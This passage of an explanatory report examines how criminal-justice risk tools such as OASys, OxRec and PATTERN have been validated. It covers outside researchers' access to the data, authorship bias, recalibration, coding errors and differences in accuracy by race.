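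New information, unlike a better algorithm, can lower that limit, which is why prison records improved the ministry's forecasts of violence more than boosting did. Philadelphia's developers gave up some possible gains of this kind by leaving out records of childhood neglect, foster care and employment. Other city departments held these records, and the software could not retrieve them at the moment someone reported for probation.

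Richer data can also include more of other people's opinions. In the unsigned Georgia project, gang affiliation was the strongest predictor of arrest. Prisoners in England have complained that assessors recorded them as gang members without evidence, and an algorithm cannot distinguish a well-founded label from a careless one.

Officers' written notes are the largest source of information that most risk scores don't use, and language models can now turn them into variables cheaply. These variables might capture threats, debts or a new relationship that no tick-box records. To test whether the notes improve forecasts, researchers would have to compare the same formula with and without them, on people assessed after the period used to build it. They would also have to remove everything written after the date of the forecast, because a single line about a later court appearance could reveal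 the outcome and produce another AUC of 0.98.

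## Tests by outside researchers: OxRec, PATTERN and the systematic reviews

Almost every accuracy figure for the OASys scores comes from their owner, the Ministry of Justice. Philip Howard helped to develop several of the scores and co-wrote the 2021 and 2024 tests. The ministry told Hamilton and Ugwudike that outside bodies had reviewed OASys, but it was not specific about the data. Reviewers can question the methods after reading a draft, but they need the underlying records to repeat the calculations.

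### Who can get the data

Hamilton and Ugwudike complained in 2023 that in more than 20 years the government had not let outside scientists analyse the data behind OASys. The ministry answered that an outside evaluation would need personal data, including protected characteristics such as race and gender. Researchers need those details to check whether a score works equally well for different groups, so the ministry's answer is a good reason to control access rather than refuse it.

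The ministry also promised to release a dataset based on OASys within 12 months, and did so after about 16. Since November 2024 accredited researchers have been able to apply to use assessments from January 2011 to December 2023, according to *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders* (2024) from ADR UK, which funds research on government records. The data have more than 1,100 variables, including ethnicity and the risk scores. They contain no names, but an identifier links each person's assessments to court, prison and probation records.

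The complaint that outsiders have no access is therefore out of date, though the ministry still decides on each application. The data stop before HMPPS introduced its current scores. The linked records come from courts, prisons and probation, not the Police National Computer, so an outside team might be unable to count cautions as the ministry does. None of the publications listed by title on the Ministry of Justice's *Data First* page for this programme is a test of the OASys scores.

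The Ministry of Justice has been less open about how officers fill in the form. In *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), a reply to Sofia Lyall of Statewatch, it refused to release the OASys manual. It argued that people who knew the exact criteria could adapt their answers to get lower scores. It also withheld further details of ARNS, the planned replacement for OASys, because the policy was still being developed. It did send a blank assessment form and some figures, including the number of assessments staff had completed in the previous year (476,474).

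The ministry has already published the points for OVP1 and the full weights for OGP2, so anyone can see that heavy drinking raises the score. This weakens the argument that people would adapt their answers. Withholding the manual makes it harder to check whether officers score people consistently, but it does not prevent a statistical test of the scores.

### Do a tool's designers report better results?

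Designers may want their tool to do well because they sell manuals and training or because their reputation depends on it. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) looked for this bias in 83 studies of nine widely used tools, covering 104 samples and 30,165 people.

They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a reoffender has the higher-risk label divided by the odds that a non-reoffender has it. A tool that is no better than chance has a ratio of 1. In the first section's invented example, the tool flagged 315 of 450 reoffenders and 165 of 550 others, so the ratio is (315/135) / (165/385), or 5.4.

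| Tools | Ratio in designers' studies | Ratio in independent studies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 |
| Actuarial instruments | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.11 |
| Structured professional judgement | 8.6 | 5.1 | 0.26 |

The ratio was twice as high in the designers' studies, but doubling the ratio does not double the accuracy. If a tool is equally good at labelling reoffenders and non-reoffenders, a ratio of 6.2 means that it labels 71% of each group correctly, and a ratio of 3.1 means 64%.

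The evidence for the effect is also fragile. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. When Singh and colleagues counted only the high band as high risk, instead of the moderate and high bands together, they found no clear effect. The two sets of studies also covered different tools. About 40% of the independent samples tested one of three tools that had no designers' studies, and the most common of these was a psychopathy checklist that its author designed to measure personality, not to predict reoffending. Differences between the tools could therefore explain part of the gap.

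Even if the effect is real, it need not involve dishonesty. Designers may train assessors better and test the tool on the kind of people it was meant for. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They found that none of the 25 studies by a tool's designer or translator disclosed the conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for disclosure.

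OASys was not among the nine tools. Its score for contact sexual offences did much worse in the 2024 test than in the 2021 study by Howard and Wakeling. The growing number of online offences is a more likely explanation than the authorship effect, because Howard was an author of both studies and the ministry published the worse result.

### OxRec: a Swedish formula in the Thames Valley

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) is a possible alternative to OVP, the OASys violence score. Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the study of authorship bias, and colleagues developed it from the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons. Of these people, 12% had a new conviction for violence within one year and 21% within two.

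OxRec has 14 items:

- **Background:** sex, age, immigrant status, civil status, education, employment, income and neighbourhood deprivation
- **Criminal history:** length of imprisonment, whether the current offence was violent, and previous violence
- **Health:** alcohol or drug use disorder, any mental disorder, and any severe mental disorder

The tool is free to use online and takes about ten minutes. Its developers have published all the weights, so anyone can check a result. The formula comes from a Cox regression, a method for studying how long people go before an event:

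risk = 1 − S^(e^L)

L is the weighted sum of a person's answers, and S is the share of people with an L of zero who would not reoffend violently during the period. For a one-year period in Sweden, S is 0.799.

*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people released into the Thames Valley police area between April 2017 and March 2018. Within one year, 31% were convicted of a violent offence or suspected of one by police, and within two years 43% were. The AUC was 0.71 for both periods. In earlier tests it was 0.70 in Tajikistan and 0.68 in the Netherlands, where the probation service now uses the tool.

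The ranking carried over from Sweden fairly well, but the percentages did not. Actual violence was two to three times as common as the Swedish formula predicted. Beaudry and colleagues therefore changed S to 0.464 and multiplied L by 0.67, which has these effects on the one-year risk:

| L | Swedish formula | Recalibrated for England |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 18% |
| −1 | 8% | 32% |
| 0 | 20% | 54% |

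Beaudry and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because the Swedish study counted only convictions, while theirs also counted people whom the police suspected. This is plausible, but the factors also seem to have mattered less in England than in Sweden. The multiplier had to shrink L by a third, and by almost half for the two-year risk.

The weaker effects may be due to poor data. Thames Valley Police had no information on education, income or severe mental disorder, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average for each. For drinking, drug use and other mental disorders, they relied on warnings recorded by police and custody staff, whereas the Swedish study had used diagnoses. With better records, OxRec might do better than 0.71.

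The "good" calibration that Beaudry and colleagues report is not strong evidence. They adjusted the formula to fit these 1,770 people and then checked it on the same people, so the overall predicted rate was bound to match the actual one. Even after the adjustment, predictions were slightly too high for low-risk people and too low for high-risk people.

At a cut-off of 40% for the two-year risk, OxRec flagged 77% of those who reoffended violently and 46% of those who did not. Of the people it flagged, 56% reoffended violently. These figures imply that about six in ten of all people released were labelled high-risk, which is too many to help a service decide where to focus its staff. Raising the cut-off to 50% lowered the false positive rate from 46% to 23%, but the tool then missed half of those who reoffended violently.

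Beaudry and colleagues argue that services can tolerate many false positives if being labelled high-risk leads only to something harmless, such as treatment. But they also suggest using OxRec to pick people for more intensive supervision under MAPPA, which can do harm. In Philadelphia's trial, high-risk men under intensive supervision were more likely to be locked up and no less likely to face new charges.

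This validation was external in that none of the people came from the Swedish data. It was not independent, because Fazel and another of OxRec's developers co-wrote the paper, as the paper discloses.

### The national test in England

A much larger English test is under way. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of people released from prison between January 2008 and December 2021, with linked education records. It is a conference abstract that gives the design but no results, and Fazel is again a co-author. Hannah Dickson, a psychologist, began a research fellowship in October 2024 and got access to the data in January 2025.

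The study could show why the Swedish percentages were wrong, because it defines violent reoffending as the Swedish study did. If the original formula fits, the extra suspects in the Thames Valley data caused most of the error. If the formula still predicts too little violence, the two populations really differ.

Dickson's team will also test whether facts such as exclusion from school improve the predictions. *Rethinking how we assess the risk of violent reoffending* (Dickson, 2025) argues for including them partly because they could show where early help might prevent violence. That would be useful even if the AUC hardly rose. But school exclusion is a static factor for an adult prisoner, and it reflects a head teacher's decision as well as a child's behaviour.

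### PATTERN: what reviewers found in the code

In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a risk tool for federal prisoners and to test and review it publicly every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), has separate points scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. On the men's general scale, a prisoner gets 35 points for being under 26 and up to 40 for his criminal history, and loses up to 12 for completing programmes.

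The score can affect how long someone stays in prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, and those who remain in the minimum or low band earn five more.

The National Institute of Justice hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review the tool and gave them the developers' data and code. They soon found mistakes, according to the institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). One variable counted every day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. Another counted people who had joined a programme as having finished it.

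Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. About one prisoner in ten would have moved to a different risk band, and just over 4% would have crossed the cutoff for the extra credit. The scoring sheets also had typing errors, which led the Federal Bureau of Prisons to reassess 1,745 people.

Hand scoring caused further mistakes. When the bureau recalculated everyone's score by computer, more than 20% of prisoners fell into a different band from the one staff had recorded. Most mismatches involved complicated items, such as incident reports, but some involved simple ones. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

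These errors weren't apparent from the AUC. The faulty version still reached 0.77 to 0.79 on its four scales, because a score can rank people well even when many of its weights are slightly wrong. The consultants found the errors by reading the code. Nobody outside the Ministry of Justice could find such errors in OASys from its published reports.

Hester and Labrecque were no longer independent after they helped to rebuild the tool as version 1.3, which came into use in 2022. They then wrote the later reviews of it. The Justice Department's library says that *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) reports PATTERN's first external validation, although Labrecque and Hester had worked on version 1.3.

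### How accurate is PATTERN?

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released between October 2018 and September 2019. The outcome was a new arrest within three years or, for general reoffending, a return to federal custody. "High risk" here combines the medium and high bands, because people in those bands cannot earn the extra credit.

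| Scale | Base rate | AUC | Precision | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 46.8% | 0.775 | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 18.9% | 0.770 | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, general | 31.4% | 0.776 | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violent | 5.5% | 0.745 | 18% | 7% | 76% |

These AUCs are higher than those of most OASys scores, but the comparison is unfair because PATTERN's reviewers counted arrests over three years, while the ministry counted convictions and cautions over two. Federal prisoners may also be easier to rank by risk, since their criminal records range from almost empty to very long.

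The general scale ranked women as accurately as men but missed a far larger share of the women who reoffended than of the men. Women averaged 20 points on their scale before release, and the cut-off for the medium band is 39, so the tool labelled few of them high risk. This helped the women, because they would have lost credit if labelled high risk.

Reassessment improved prediction more in PATTERN than in OASys. On the men's general scale, the AUC rose from 0.739 for the first assessment in prison to 0.775 for the last, so the last assessment ranked 36 more pairs in every 1,000 correctly. Howard and Dixon had found a gain of about five pairs per 1,000 for OVP1. However, many years may separate the first and last assessments in a long federal sentence, and about a third of the average fall in men's scores came from getting older.

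### Errors by race, in both directions

A score should mean the same for everyone who has it. The review's counts give these three-year reoffending rates for men in each band:

| Band | White, general | Black, general | Native American, general | White, violent | Black, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 56% | 9% | 12% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 78% | 19% | 24% |
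| High | 80% | 76% | 87% | 32% | 43% |

On the general scale, Black men reoffended less often than White men in the same band, and the reviewers estimated the difference at 6.6 percentage points between men with the same score. PATTERN therefore overpredicted general reoffending by Black men relative to White men. It underpredicted their violent reoffending, as Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a new violent arrest than White men with the same score. The OASys score for serious violence also underpredicted for Black people, so the results from both countries contradict the claim that such tools consistently exaggerate Black people's risk.

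Among women with the same general score, Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than White women, and Hispanic women 4.4 points less likely. Native American women were 11.1 points more likely.

PATTERN's general label fails both fairness tests from the COMPAS dispute. Its false positive rate was 41% for Black men and 19% for White men. Its precision was also lower for Black men, at 66% compared with 72% for White men, whereas Northpointe could reply to ProPublica that the COMPAS label was at least as reliable for Black defendants.

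The main problem for Native American men is false reassurance, since more than half of those in the low band reoffended. Hamilton and Ugwudike describe a related case that the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2018. An Indigenous prisoner named Ewert objected to risk tools that nobody had tested on Indigenous people. The court ruled that using them was unlawful because the law required information about prisoners to be accurate, and the prison service could not show that it was.

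### What the Justice Department has tried

Before PATTERN was used, its developers removed age at first arrest and voluntary surrender, two items they thought worsened racial disparities. In 2022 the attorney general also changed the risk bands for general reoffending. This reduced the racial gap in who is labelled high-risk, but moving a cut-off cannot change each group's reoffending rate at a given score.

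The overprediction for Black men has grown. It was not statistically significant for those released in 2014 and 2015, but rose to 2 points for 2016 releases, 3 points for 2017 and more than 6 points for 2019. The 2024 review calls this kind of disparity the agency's leading concern.

The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on an outcome measure that counts convictions instead of arrests. This might help, but biased arrests are more likely to be hiding part of the overprediction for Black men than causing it. If police arrest Black men more readily, Black men should have more new arrests than White men with the same score, and they had fewer.

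All four reviews studied people released before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so none shows how well it works once staff act on the scores. The next review was to be the first to include people released under the new system. Reviews are required every year, but in January 2026 the newest PATTERN review that the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed was still the one from August 2024.

### What most validation studies leave out

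PATTERN's reviewers published full tables of correct and incorrect labels, which is unusual. Singh and colleagues found 251 eligible studies of the nine tools they reviewed, but only 31 (12%) contained the counts needed to work out false positives at the standard cut-offs. They requested data for another 164 studies and got usable data for 52. Researchers had checked the outcome against a second source in only three of the 104 samples analysed, for example by comparing convictions with people's own accounts.

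Citing a 2022 systematic review of sentencing tools by Fazel and colleagues, Beaudry and colleagues report that few high-quality external validations exist and that most tools have never been tested outside the setting where they were developed. They add that tests of well-known tools, including COMPAS, tend to have too few people and a high risk of bias. Many give only an AUC, with no error rates or calibration.

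Beaudry and colleagues make the same criticism of OVP. They accept that its published AUC of 0.72 was about the same as OxRec's 0.71, but object that nobody had published its calibration and that its false positive rates came from arbitrary cut-offs. Howard and Dixon had chosen those cut-offs so that each band would hold the same share of people as in an older tool, Risk Matrix 2000/V, and they could compare the two.

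Some of this applies to OxRec too. Beaudry and colleagues say they chose their cut-offs in advance, but they explain in a note to their results that they based them partly on how common violence turned out to be in the English data. They also conclude that OxRec predicts better than other tools, but their comparison with OVP does not support this.

The ministry's 2024 test, published a year later, found OVP1 well calibrated overall, which answers the main objection. Unlike OxRec's recalibrated formula, OVP1 passed this test on people whose records were not used to set its percentages.

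The test focused on ranking and calibration, so readers have to calculate false positive rates themselves, which they can do where Craik and colleagues give the number of people and the reoffending rate in each band. If the top two of RSR's four bands are treated as high risk, they include 44% of the people who had a proven serious reoffence, with a false positive rate of 16% and a precision of 6%. Officers and Parole Board members would find such figures easier to use than a C-index of 0.7.

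The objection about independence still applies to the 2024 test, which the ministry ran on its own data with one of OVP's developers. The ministry has since replaced OVP1. To let outsiders test the new score, it would have to publish the full formula and add assessments from 2026 onwards to the data that researchers can use. It could also give the code to a few researchers, which is how the errors in PATTERN came to light.
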